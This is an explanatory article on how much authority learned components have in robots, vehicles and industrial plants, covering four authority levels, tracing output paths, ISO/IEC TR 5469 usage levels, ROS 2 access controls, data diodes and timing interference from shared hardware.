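# Authority levels for AI components in robots: read-only, advisory, command-capable and safety-gating

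## What does it mean for a learned component to have authority over a machine?

Robots, vehicles and industrial plants increasingly use learned components, which are parts of their software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include a vision model that detects people in a camera image and a language model that turns "fetch the blue crate" into a sequence of steps. Learned components make mistakes, and how much a mistake matters depends on what the output is connected to. If a vision model overlooks a person, it does little damage when its output is only recorded in a spreadsheet, but it can injure someone when its output steers a vehicle.

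A component's authority is the strongest effect it can have on the machine without a new human decision. Authority has four broad levels: read-only, advisory, command-capable and safety-gating.

### The control loop

A machine that acts on its surroundings runs a loop. Sensors such as cameras and laser scanners measure the world, and perception software turns the measurements into a description, such as "person, three metres ahead, walking left". A planner then chooses what to do, and a controller converts that choice into commands for the actuators (the motors, brakes and grippers). The machine moves, the scene changes, and the sensors measure again, usually many times a second.

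A learned component can sit almost anywhere in this loop. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose vision-language model as the planner. The model receives camera images and chooses waypoints for a robot arm, and ordinary software works out the joint movements. Other designs train one network to turn pixels into motor commands. A learned component can also only monitor the loop, or sit between the planner and the actuators and determine which commands get through.

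An imaginary warehouse robot has a wheeled base and an arm. Its top speed is 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. It brakes at 2 m/s², and commands take 0.1 seconds to start having an effect. A camera model on board detects people and obstacles and outputs a list of labelled boxes. The model contains nothing about wheels. But if the planner steers by that list without a person checking in between, a missing box leads to a wrong wheel speed a fraction of a second later. A component's authority therefore depends on how it is connected to the rest of the machine, and can't be determined by examining the component alone.

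### Capability, autonomy and responsibility

A component's authority is what it is permitted to do, which may be less than what it can do. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, a governance proposal from the company Wybe Labs, complain that the robotics industry treats a successful demonstration as permission. In their example, a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin. Even if the robot could hand it over, it should refuse and call a nurse, because nobody has authorised it to give medication. Eide and Holt acknowledge that the proposal's numerical thresholds are untested, but the distinction between capability and authority does not depend on them.

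A robot can also have authority to do something it isn't permitted to do, where authority means what can happen before a person steps in. Suppose the warehouse manual forbids the robot to enter the loading bay, but nothing in the software prevents it. The robot still has the authority to enter, because a written rule reduces authority only when something enforces it.

Authority is separate from autonomy, which concerns how long a component acts unsupervised. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to act without user involvement, and treats it as a design choice separate from capability. A logging program can run unsupervised for a year and never affect the machine. An automatic emergency brake may act for only one second in a year, but it has a great deal of authority during that second.

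Responsibility means answering for the result, and it always rests with a person or an organisation. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, treat control, ability, authority, autonomy, responsibility and accountability as distinct but related terms. Designs go wrong when these do not match. For example, a floor supervisor has responsibility without authority if they must answer for every collision but have neither the time nor the button to prevent one.

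### The four levels

One question sorts components into levels: what is the strongest effect the output can have before a person decides anything?

A read-only component has no authority over the machine. It receives data, but it has no path to the machine's controls and gives nobody instructions. At this level, the warehouse camera model writes a count of people per aisle to a log, which engineers study at the end of the month.

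An advisory component recommends actions, and a person decides whether to carry them out. The camera model's detections now appear on the floor supervisor's tablet, with a suggestion to send the robot down another aisle. The robot keeps to its route until the supervisor accepts the suggestion.

The output of a command-capable component reaches the actuators without a person approving each action. Here the camera model feeds the planner directly, and the planner slows, swerves or moves the arm in response. A supervisor may still be watching with a hand near the stop button, but the component is not advisory, because the motion starts before the supervisor acts. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an article on driver assistance, gives human response times ranging from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds when the situation needs thought. At top speed, the warehouse robot covers three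 metres in two seconds.

A safety-gating component's output determines whether commands from the software driving the robot are allowed, limited, replaced or stopped. For example, when a camera model with this authority detects a person in the robot's path, the forward command does not reach the wheels.

The model is the same in all four cases, with the same weights and the same error rate.

The test also clarifies some confusing terms, especially "propose", because a proposal to a program is very different from a proposal to a person. In the system that Lou and colleagues built, the vision-language model issues what they call motion proposals. An executor, which is conventional software, uses fresh measurements to check each one against joint limits, the workspace and the robot's own body, and can reject it. No person approves the individual motions, so the model is command-capable within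 the executor's limits. The planners in *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot framework evaluated only in simulation, are also command-capable within limits. They propose actions, but only a supervisor program dispatches them, and no learned proposal can relax a declared site rule.

"Read-only" is just as ambiguous. The *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), written for a particle detector at CERN, starts with an assistant that can query telemetry, alarm histories and documentation and cannot execute anything. The proposal calls this mode read-only, but the assistant is advisory once it tells an operator what to do. It would still be advisory in a later stage, when it would suggest specific commands, each with a preview that an operator must confirm. The proposal's "safety gating" covers user access rights, the operator's confirmation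 and deterministic checks in the control software, and the learned assistant performs none of these.

The four names are useful descriptions, but no standards body has adopted them as a formal scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) observes that terminology in robotics is changing faster than the standards. Formal schemes do exist, but they divide authority differently. For example, the US military's software control categories grade how much command software has over hazardous functions, as Tran, Tran and Tran explain in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (2022).

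Read-only, advisory and command-capable form a sequence, each allowing more than the one before. Safety-gating is a different kind of authority, not the next step in that sequence. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) separates proposing actions from approving them for execution, and a gate does the approving. The gate in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) has only three outputs, authorize, defer and reject, so it cannot send the warehouse robot to a shelf or close its gripper.

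A command-capable component causes harm through the commands it issues, while a safety gate causes harm by failing to intervene, often where people have come to rely on it and stand closer to the machine than they otherwise would. A gate can also produce a false stop, intervening when there is no hazard. A gate that can replace commands as well as block them also has some command authority, because its output can move the machine.

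### Hazards, safety functions and safe states

Engineers had a vocabulary for protective equipment long before learned components arrived. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which adopts the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, takes most of its safety definitions from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the warehouse robot's moving base or arm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so a machine can count as safe with some risk remaining.

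A safety function protects against a specific hazard by bringing a machine to a safe state or keeping it there. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, give the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples. A person triggers an emergency stop, typically with a red button, while the machine triggers a protective stop itself, for instance when someone walks into its working area. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly when a hazard arises. Padding on a robot's arm also makes it safer, but it falls outside functional safety because it computes nothing and doesn't have to act at a particular moment.

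The standard uses "safe state" in its definition of a safety function, but its list of terms has no entry for it. The term means a condition in which the machine poses no intolerable risk. For the base of the warehouse robot, that normally means standing still. A safe state is harder to specify for the arm, because cutting the power may drop a heavy crate held at head height, and freezing in place is the wrong response if the arm has pinned someone's hand against a rack.

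None of this corresponds exactly to the four levels. A camera model that helps the planner route around people probably makes collisions rarer, but it performs a safety function only if the robot's designers rely on it to control a particular hazard. They then need evidence that it works, which is difficult to provide for a learned component. Egawa and Mariani distinguish a fault (an abnormal condition, such as a cracked lens), an error (a wrong value, such as an undetected person) and a failure (the robot can no longer do what its designers required, such as stopping in time). In conventional equipment, engineers can often trace an error back to a fault, but a learned model can miss a person even when the lens is clean, the electronics are healthy and the code runs exactly as written.

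### How much authority

A component's authority level describes where its output goes, but not how strongly that output can affect the machine. Two command-capable components can differ enormously in this respect. Authority also varies in magnitude, rate, duration, number of repetitions and scope.

Aviation engineers have quantified the first two for decades. *Piloted Simulator Investigation of Techniques to Achieve Attitude Command Response* (Key and Heffley, 2002) describes US Army helicopters in which two kinds of servo help the pilot. One moves at around 100% of stick travel per second but is limited to about 10% of travel in either direction. It can reach that limit in a tenth of a second, which is tolerable because the pilot still has 90% of the control left to oppose it if it jams there. The other servo can use the full range but moves at only about 10% of travel per second, so a runaway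 takes about ten seconds to cross the range and the pilot has time to notice.

Flying at night is much easier when the fast servo holds the helicopter at whatever tilt the pilot sets, but these limits prevent that because the servo would need almost as much authority as the pilot. Key and Heffley were looking for ways to get part of that benefit without raising the limit.

For road vehicles, the natural way to measure a component's authority is by whether the driver has time to react. The *Safety* page for openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai, says the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to respond. Under the steering limits, the car takes 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move one metre sideways. An alert driver can respond in that time but a distracted one probably cannot, so the page requires the driver to pay attention at all times.

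Repetition is the dimension of authority that designers most easily overlook, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of doing so. MCAS, a conventional, non-learned flight-control function, pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), found that each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its current position. When the pilots intervened by trimming the nose back up, releasing the trim switch reset MCAS, which commanded nose-down again five seconds later. With one faulty sensor, this cycle could repeat until the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator alone.

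Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019) recounts the investigators' finding that Boeing's safety assessment had considered only a single three-second activation of up to 0.81 degrees, and neither repeated activations nor the system's maximum authority. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the full movement available at low speed was 2.5 degrees, about three times as much, and that Boeing did not test it in a simulator. Two crashes killed 346 people. The redesign permits one activation per event and stops the stabiliser at a point that leaves the pilots enough elevator to control the aircraft. The second change matters for any machine that takes commands in small steps, because a limit on each command does not limit their sum. If the warehouse robot's arm may move at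 most 5 cm per command, twenty commands can still move it a metre.

Duration and scope are easier to restrict in software. In *LEASH* (2026), a safety design for robots that run on AI planners, the planner has no standing permission to act. Three gates issue temporary permissions, called leases, each covering one task, one action or one monitored operation. The surrounding software enforces the lease before anything moves. Eide and Holt restrict scope by limiting each authorisation to one robot, one class of task and one site, so a good record in a warehouse does not count towards authorisation in a care home.

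A statement of authority that covers all five dimensions is specific enough to check. For the warehouse camera model, it might say that detections may slow the base, to a stop if necessary and as often as they occur, at no more than 2 m/s². They may never raise its speed, and they have no effect on the arm. These rules would apply only in the picking aisles and only until the current task ends.

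## How do engineers decide which authority level a component has?

To state a component's authority accurately, an engineer has to know everywhere its output goes. Tracing the output is more reliable than reading the design documents, because the documents record what the designers intended and other teams often find new uses for the output later.

### Tracing the paths

The engineer first lists everything the component outputs, including by-products such as confidence scores, timestamps and error codes, because other software can read those too. For each output, the engineer finds every program, file, screen and cable that receives it, then everything downstream of those. Each path ends at an actuator, a person, a safety function or a point where nothing reads the data.

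Engineers next identify the strongest effect that each path could have before a person makes a new decision. That effect sets the path's level, and the component takes the level of its strongest path, whatever its designers intended. A component that both issues commands and gates them needs both labels.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, apply a similar rule to software that helps run cloud services. They classified 22 systems built on language models by what each did in its evaluation. Fourteen only gave advice. Six could also choose their own diagnostic queries but could not change anything, and two could alter the running service. Robot engineers need a stricter rule, because an evaluation shows only what a system did during the tests, and a path that has carried only harmless values so far could still carry a harmful one.

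Some connections can both report data and accept commands. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a service mesh, a layer that routes requests between cloud programs. It can redirect traffic as well as report on it, so they argue for keeping read access separate from write access. Motor drives can pose the same problem if the port that reports a wheel's speed also accepts commands to change it.

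### A hidden path in the warehouse robot

Suppose the design documents for the warehouse robot describe its camera model as advisory. The model produces people counts for the log, boxes on the supervisor's tablet, and a visibility score between 0 and 1, which the maintenance team uses to decide when to clean the lens.

A year later, an engineer on the navigation team notices that the robot drives too fast in dusty aisles. The engineer changes the speed module to slow the robot to 0.5 m/s whenever the visibility score falls below 0.6. The camera model has not changed, and the documents still describe the score as monitoring data.

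| Output | Where it goes | Strongest effect before a person decides | Level on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per aisle | Log file, which engineers study monthly | None | Read-only |
| Labelled boxes | Supervisor's tablet | A suggestion to use another aisle | Advisory |
| Visibility score | Maintenance screen | A suggestion to clean the lens | Advisory |
| Visibility score | Speed module, planner, wheels | The robot travels at 1.5 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s | Command-capable |

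The last row makes the whole model command-capable. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the robot needs about 11 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s and about 71 cm from 1.5 m/s. If the model wrongly gives a dusty aisle a score of 0.9, the robot needs about six times the distance to stop where its sensors perform worst.

The authority level also depends on where the speed module sits. If the module comes after the planner and caps the speed the planner requests, the score determines whether a command goes through unchanged, so the model is safety-gating. If the designers rely on that cap to prevent collisions, the model is part of a safety function, which can bring legal as well as technical duties.

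A model's output can also reach the wheels through stored data. If the route planner loads last month's people counts every night to find quiet aisles, the logged counts affect where the robot drives a month later. If an engineer must approve the new route map first, that decision interrupts the path, and the model is advisory there.

Engineers can find many of these connections by searching the code for every program that reads an output. They can find others with a physical test, such as lifting the robot's wheels off the ground, forcing the visibility score to 0 and then to 1, and watching whether the wheel speed changes.

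### The usage levels of ISO/IEC TR 5469

Functional safety engineers instead classify learned components by how close they are to a safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives an example scheme with six usage levels and three technology classes. It also notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it.

The technology class describes how well engineers can check the component. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand would normally be Class I. Existing standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, they cannot identify such methods. One component can span several classes. For example, the software libraries underneath a neural network may be Class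 I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, where it can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate method known |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but without automated decisions, as in some diagnostics | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate method known |
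| B1 | A development tool only, for a function that can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate method known |
| B2 | A development tool only, for a function without automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate method known |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No adequate method known |
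| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

Level D is the only level at which the technology class makes no difference. It is also the only one that allows a component to keep learning in service; at the other five, learning must finish during development. Designers therefore benefit greatly if they can justify level D.

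The scheme is voluntary guidance. Standards bodies are working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its first part contains requirements and works alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

### Where the usage levels and the four names diverge

The closest match is between level A1 and safety-gating. A learned camera model that stops the warehouse robot when a person steps in front of it is normally both. But a learned gate that keeps the robot out of the loading bay only to avoid congestion doesn't protect anyone from a hazard, so it isn't at level A1 even though it gates commands.

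Level A2 has no fixed counterpart among the four authority levels. A model that checks the robot's laser scanner for wear is advisory if it reports to a technician, but safety-gating if its report can stop the robot automatically. The B levels have no counterpart because the four names describe components in a running machine. For example, engineers might use a learned tool to choose the robot's braking thresholds without installing it on the robot. The tool has no authority over the robot, but a mistake in its output could get past the engineers' review and into the safety function.

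The mapping is least useful at level C, which can include both components that move the robot and components that only display suggestions. A learned planner is normally at this level because it affects how often the robot drives towards people and how often the laser scanner has to stop it. The tablet that suggests a different aisle can also be at level C if the supervisor's choice of aisle changes how often the scanner intervenes.

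Read-only components often belong at usage level D, but a command-capable model that controls only the colour of a status light might belong there too. Engineers therefore can't infer a component's usage level from its authority level, or the other way round. A useful specification gives both, for example "command-capable, usage level C".

### Stages of work and declared permissions

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had a related scheme long before language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages to give an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own degree of automation, from fully manual to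 fully automatic.

The scale for the decision stage has ten points. At point five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At point six, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. The boundary between advisory and command-capable falls between these two points, because at point six the machine can move when the person does nothing.

This model explains how a highly automated component can have very little authority. The warehouse camera model automates the first two stages completely, even when its output only goes to a log. But the stages are less helpful for finding hidden paths. The visibility score looks like a product of the analysis stage, yet it sets the wheel speed. The model also has no separate stage for a gate that can only refuse another component's commands.

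In a later reply to comments by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models, which are based on human information processing, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The distinction between a stage of work and its degree of automation can still hold, because this criticism is about how well the models predict behaviour.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for evaluating actions that language models recommend in industrial plants. It divides authority into three configurations, based on what a plant's operators permit. In A0 (Advisory), the model may explain a problem, recommend checks and suggest escalation, but it can't issue executable instructions that directly change the plant. In A1 (Supervised), it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. In A2 (Constrained autonomous), it may propose actions within a predefined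 grammar and operating range. These labels are unrelated to A1 and A2 in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which is likely to cause confusion on projects that use both.

A0 and A1 are advisory by the path-tracing test, and A2 is command-capable if the plant carries out the proposals without approval. ADMITBench thus distinguishes a general suggestion from a specific command that needs only a person's approval, both of which count as advisory under the four names. The benchmark has no configuration for a learned gate.

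Path tracing finds the authority a component has, while ADMITBench takes the permitted authority as given and checks whether a proposed action stays within it. In one distillation-column test case, the model has to refer the problem to someone else because it lacks the authority to adjust the plant, so even a technically sound adjustment would fail the test. The model's authority may narrow when sensor data deteriorate, but the model cannot widen it by arguing that a larger action is necessary.

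ADMITBench would not detect a hidden path, because it examines the model's proposal and not the plant's wiring. A model could pass every test in A0 while another program fed the model's output to a valve. The framework covers only two plant profiles so far, and Misra and colleagues say that a pass is not safety certification.

### A hydrogen forecast at level D

Much can depend on the choice between levels C and D, as one recent design shows. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) describe a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. Hydrogen can leak into an enclosed space on board, and it becomes flammable at a concentration of about 4% in air. An emergency shutdown system with conventional logic closes the valves automatically when the sensors detect that concentration.

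The learned system is supposed to warn operators before this happens. Seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. Another model forecasts how the gas will spread, with a range of uncertainty. If the forecast approaches the flammable limit, the display recommends measures such as slower fuelling, water sprinklers or ventilation. The operators decide whether to act, and the learned system cannot operate any equipment.

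By the path-tracing test, this system is advisory. Flehmig and colleagues agree, but they place it at usage level D and present its advisory role as a consequence of that level. Engineers should instead determine the level from the paths.

There is a reasonable case for level D. The shutdown system doesn't use the forecast and would work the same way without it. The learned system uses copies of the shutdown sensors' readings, so it shouldn't be able to disturb the originals. ISO/IEC TR 5469 places a simulation that helps a human supervisor compare decisions at "Level C or D". Flehmig and colleagues describe the classification as their own interpretation and the design as a starting point for further risk assessment.

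But the path continues from the display through the operators to the fuelling rate, the ventilation and the emergency shutdown, which they can also trigger by hand. The system's stated purpose is to let the operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown. It is therefore meant to reduce the demand rate, which is how often the safety system has to act. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives a technique that increases or decreases the demand rate as its example of level C.

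The demand rate contributes directly to the risk. For a safety system that acts only occasionally, the expected number of dangerous failures per year is roughly the demand rate multiplied by the probability that the system fails when needed. A shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands and faces two demands a year would have one dangerous failure in 500 years. If operators trust a reassuring forecast and leave small leaks alone, demands might rise to six a year, which would mean one dangerous failure in about 167 years even though the shutdown hardware is just as reliable.

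The forecasts could realistically mislead operators. In testing, the second model's average error was about 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen when it used the estimated leak rate, and the flammable limit is 4%. Errors near the limit may be smaller, because the average includes much higher concentrations. The data came from experiments and simulations of a 5.8-metre channel, not from a ship. Flehmig and colleagues also say that active measures such as ventilation are a challenge for the model, so the forecast may become less reliable once operators act on it.

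The designers could limit this risk by assuming that every leak will require a shutdown and making the shutdown system reliable enough for that. Then a bad forecast that only delayed the operators could not push the demand rate above the planned figure. Level C would still describe a well-designed forecast better, because it explicitly includes techniques that reduce risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable.

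If the system were reclassified, its technology class would matter again, and it could no longer keep learning in service. Flehmig and colleagues point out that level D permits online updating and makes it easier to introduce AI into safety-critical systems. These advantages are a good reason to ask for evidence that the operators' reactions have no effect on the safety function.

### How a level is enforced

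Many warehouse robots run on ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, according to *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026). ROS 2 programs, called nodes, exchange messages on named channels called topics. Without access controls, a camera node could publish wheel commands even if nobody intended it to.

ROS 2's security tools can prevent this with a permissions file. *Setting access controls*, from the ROS 2 documentation, shows how to restrict a node to publishing on a single topic. The file is digitally signed, and anyone who changes it must sign it again before the new policy takes effect. A node has access only if a rule grants it, according to ROS 2's design article on access policies. For the warehouse robot, the rules could let the camera model publish boxes, counts and scores but not wheel commands. To enforce the advisory level, the rules would let only the program behind the tablet's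 accept button publish a change of route.

These rules don't automatically close the hidden path. The camera model may publish its visibility score, but a problem arises when the speed module reads it. Engineers can deny the speed module permission to subscribe to that topic, but a third node might still republish the score under another name. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in humanoid robots, describes a system called Picaros that attaches secrecy labels to data in ROS 2 and restricts how that data can be used downstream. Picaros is designed to prevent data leaks, but similar labels could keep monitoring data from reaching the controls.

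Permissions can also be too broad. They apply to an enclave, which OSRF defines as a process or group of processes that share an identity and access rules. According to the ROS 2 design article on enclaves, one enclave can cover a single process, a whole robot or a swarm. If the warehouse robot has only one enclave, the camera model shares the planner's permission to move the wheels.

Even with precise permissions, a message may be false. *Seeing is Not Believing* points out that the protections apply once a message enters the communication system and do not establish that it matches the physical world. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes two further weaknesses. Security adds processing to each message, which is a particular problem for control topics that run 100 to 1,000 times a second. A tampered copy of the ROS 2 security tools can also steal the keys and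 let an attacker impersonate a trusted node.

A separate network adds a barrier outside the robot's software. The gateway in *ROS2 Connect* (2026) forwards data only for interfaces that the operator defined in advance, and rejects attempts to publish anywhere else. For a read-only component, engineers can use a one-way link, with a transmitter on the robot's side and only a receiver on the other, so that a mistake in the permissions file cannot create a return path over that link.

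Engineers also need to separate processors, because a component can affect a machine without sending it a message. If the camera model shares a computer with the braking software, it can delay the brakes by using too much memory or processing time. Shajari (2026) makes a related point about software agents in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*: the control an informational action needs depends on its effects, including the resources it consumes.

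ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions sandboxes and hypervisors as ways to provide the segregation that level D requires. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, and a hypervisor divides one computer into several virtual ones. A stronger arrangement for the warehouse robot would put the motor controller on its own processor, with its own power supply and no cable from the computer that runs the camera model.

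## What can go wrong when the component can only read data?

A read-only component can still slow a computer it shares with the controls, give an intruder a way in, leak a plant's drawings or leave people believing that a faulty machine is healthy. The risk depends largely on how engineers build the component's access to data, and industrial plants have the most experience with that.

### Pushing data out

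The main guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies. This voluntary guidance covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. The agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes only the features or summaries the model needs out to the AI system. The model has no standing connection into the control network, so an attacker who takes over the model does not gain a route to the controls.

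If the data must continue to a business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers. A staging buffer is an intermediate store that the control network writes to and the model reads from. Operators keep a record of what passes through it.

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, describes a layout with two historians (databases of a plant's measurements). The plant copies data one way from the first historian to the second, which sits in a buffer zone between the control and business networks. Analysts query only the copy, so a badly written request for ten years of data cannot slow the original.

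A "one-way" connection can mean several things. NCSC wants every connection to start inside the control network, so that no port has to accept connections from outside. But most connections still carry replies, and a hostile server can put something harmful in a reply. A stricter version uses UDP, a protocol that lets a computer send data without waiting for an answer, with network rules that block traffic in the other direction. Someone can still change those rules by mistake, so a high-risk site may prefer a data diode, a one-way link enforced by hardware. Carrasco Velilla's design for a university's factory uses an optocoupler, which has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other.

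The warehouse robot needs its diode on board because ordinary Wi-Fi requires the receiver to send acknowledgments back. The diode would sit between the computer that drives the robot and a second computer that holds the camera model, the log and the radio. The second computer can't ask the first to resend a lost message, so the first should number its messages so that missing ones can be detected.

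With this layout, nothing the camera model outputs can move the robot over that link, even if the model is wrong or an attacker has replaced it. No accuracy test could give an assurance this strong. But the assurance holds only if the link is the sole connection between the two computers, they share no processor, memory or power supply, and nobody carries the model's output back to the robot by another route. The layout also doesn't keep the data secret or make the log correct.

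### A read-only design that gained a return path

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industry, developed a similar design, NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA). NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI's *MTP and NOA* (2021) describes a second data channel that runs beside a plant's existing control system and leaves the core process untouched. Data leave through "NOA diodes", and a server collects them for monitoring and optimisation software, which may include AI. According to PROCESS Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation*, the specification for the security gateway requires a one-way flow without feedback. Bayer uses NOA to collect data on the condition of more than 4,000 analytical measuring points, so technicians can diagnose an instrument before they go to repair it.

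Pakala and Diedrich's *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 "Verification of Request" concept* (2025) explains that the original NOA recommendation gave outside software read-only access, but a later one, NE 178, lets monitoring and optimisation software write to devices. Each outside request must first pass a series of checks. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* lists these as authentication and authorisation, verification, mapping, acceptance, and verification of the mapping.

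A return path can help an optimiser save more energy, because an operator doesn't have to retype each of its suggestions. But the plant's protection then depends on the checks as well as the diode, and an optimiser whose requests take effect without a person's approval is command-capable. In a related arrangement, engineers install one diode in each direction and let software manage both flows. NCSC calls this an anti-pattern, a design to avoid.

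### Read-only in name only

A component documented as read-only may in fact be able to write. Shared credentials are one cause. If the logging software signs in with the maintenance team's account, it can do anything the technicians can. CISA recommends that the AI system have its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of users and other machines. Engineers can then give that identity fewer rights and see when someone misuses it.

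The protocol can also let a component that should only read data send write commands. Modbus, which is common in industrial plants, carries both reads and writes, like the motor-drive port that reports and sets a wheel's speed. The original version of Modbus has no authentication. NCSC describes firewalls that inspect each message, tell read commands from write commands and block unexpected ones. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt it first, so an attacker who compromises the firewall can undermine the connection it protects.

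Even a correct configuration may not last. A technician might open a connection for a supplier's remote support and forget to close it, or a software update might add one that the plant's engineers don't know about. NCSC notes that operators sometimes switch off monitoring rules during maintenance, when many of these changes happen, to avoid false alarms.

The most direct way to check that access is read-only is to try to write. For the warehouse robot, an engineer lifts the wheels off the ground, signs in on the logging computer with the camera model's credentials and sends a small wheel command. The wheels should stay still and the attempt should trigger an alert. Engineers should repeat the test after every update, and between tests they can compare network traffic with the list of permitted flows.

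### Delays on shared hardware

A read-only model can still delay a robot's controls when the two share a computer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots*, simulated a chip that runs a language model alongside a robot's motor controller. When nothing could interrupt the model's computations, the controller missed 74% of its deadlines. Faster memory alone only reduced this to 72%. The controller met every deadline once the design also divided the model's work into slices, gave the controller priority between slices and shortened the robot's decision step. The simulated model was a planner, but a model that only wrote to a log could occupy the chip in the same way.

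Reserving a processor core for the controls may not protect them from delays. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) reports that background work, such as telemetry and health monitoring, can delay even a process on an isolated core, because the programs still share the operating system, drivers and memory. *Ripple* (2026) measured the effect of shared memory on a board with a conventional processor and a graphics processor. When the graphics processor was streaming data, the average memory access on the conventional processor took 284 nanoseconds instead of 126. A calculation that needed no memory traffic ran at its usual speed.

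Each of these delays is tiny, but a control program may access memory millions of times. If these and other delays added 0.2 seconds to the warehouse robot's reaction time at top speed, its stopping distance would grow from 71 cm to about 1 metre.

Accuracy tests can miss timing failures. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026), a model running on a conventional processor under combined load exceeded its 100-millisecond limit in at least a quarter of runs, but its accuracy changed by less than 1%.

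Engineers therefore need to time the control loop itself while the model is at full load and someone is running the largest query they expect. They should use measuring equipment that is separate from the computer under test. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) compared a small computer's own timings with external measurements, but the researchers could not match the two in three runs under heavy storage load. On the warehouse robot, an engineer can attach a probe to the brake signal and measure how long it takes to change after someone steps in front of the laser scanner.

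Separate hardware makes such delays much less dangerous. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), the speed and steering loop runs 100 times a second on its own microcontroller, so it keeps running even if the camera stream, the Wi-Fi and the neural network all stall. If its inputs become too old, it brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Software alone is harder to rely on for robots that use ROS 2. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) still lists predictable interaction with AI accelerators as a topic for future research.

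The network between the computers also has limited capacity. In a fictional example, CISA requires that collecting data for a maintenance model never push a plant's network use above 80% of its bandwidth.

### What the data reveals to an attacker

A data diode does not protect data from theft on the receiving side, because its purpose is to let data out. CISA warns that network diagrams, equipment inventories, logic diagrams and safety information have lasting value to attackers. A temperature or pressure reading normally loses value sooner, but a model trained on such readings may retain them for much longer. Collecting all this data in one place also makes it easier to plan an attack on a specific piece of equipment.

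A thief could learn little from the warehouse robot's people counts alone beyond when each aisle is busy. With the camera images, floor map and braking thresholds as well, the thief could work out where the robot drives fastest and how close a person can get before it reacts.

Engineers can check for excess data by recording a day of outbound traffic and comparing every field with what the model's users need. CISA also recommends logging how much data leaves each device and under which identity, which helps reveal a sudden bulk copy. If users need only monthly counts, the second computer on the robot can count the people and delete the images immediately, so there is less to steal.

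### False reassurance

Even when a model only produces a log and recommends nothing, people may take the absence of a warning as evidence that all is well and stop checking for themselves. This problem is separate from the errors people make when they follow a model's advice.

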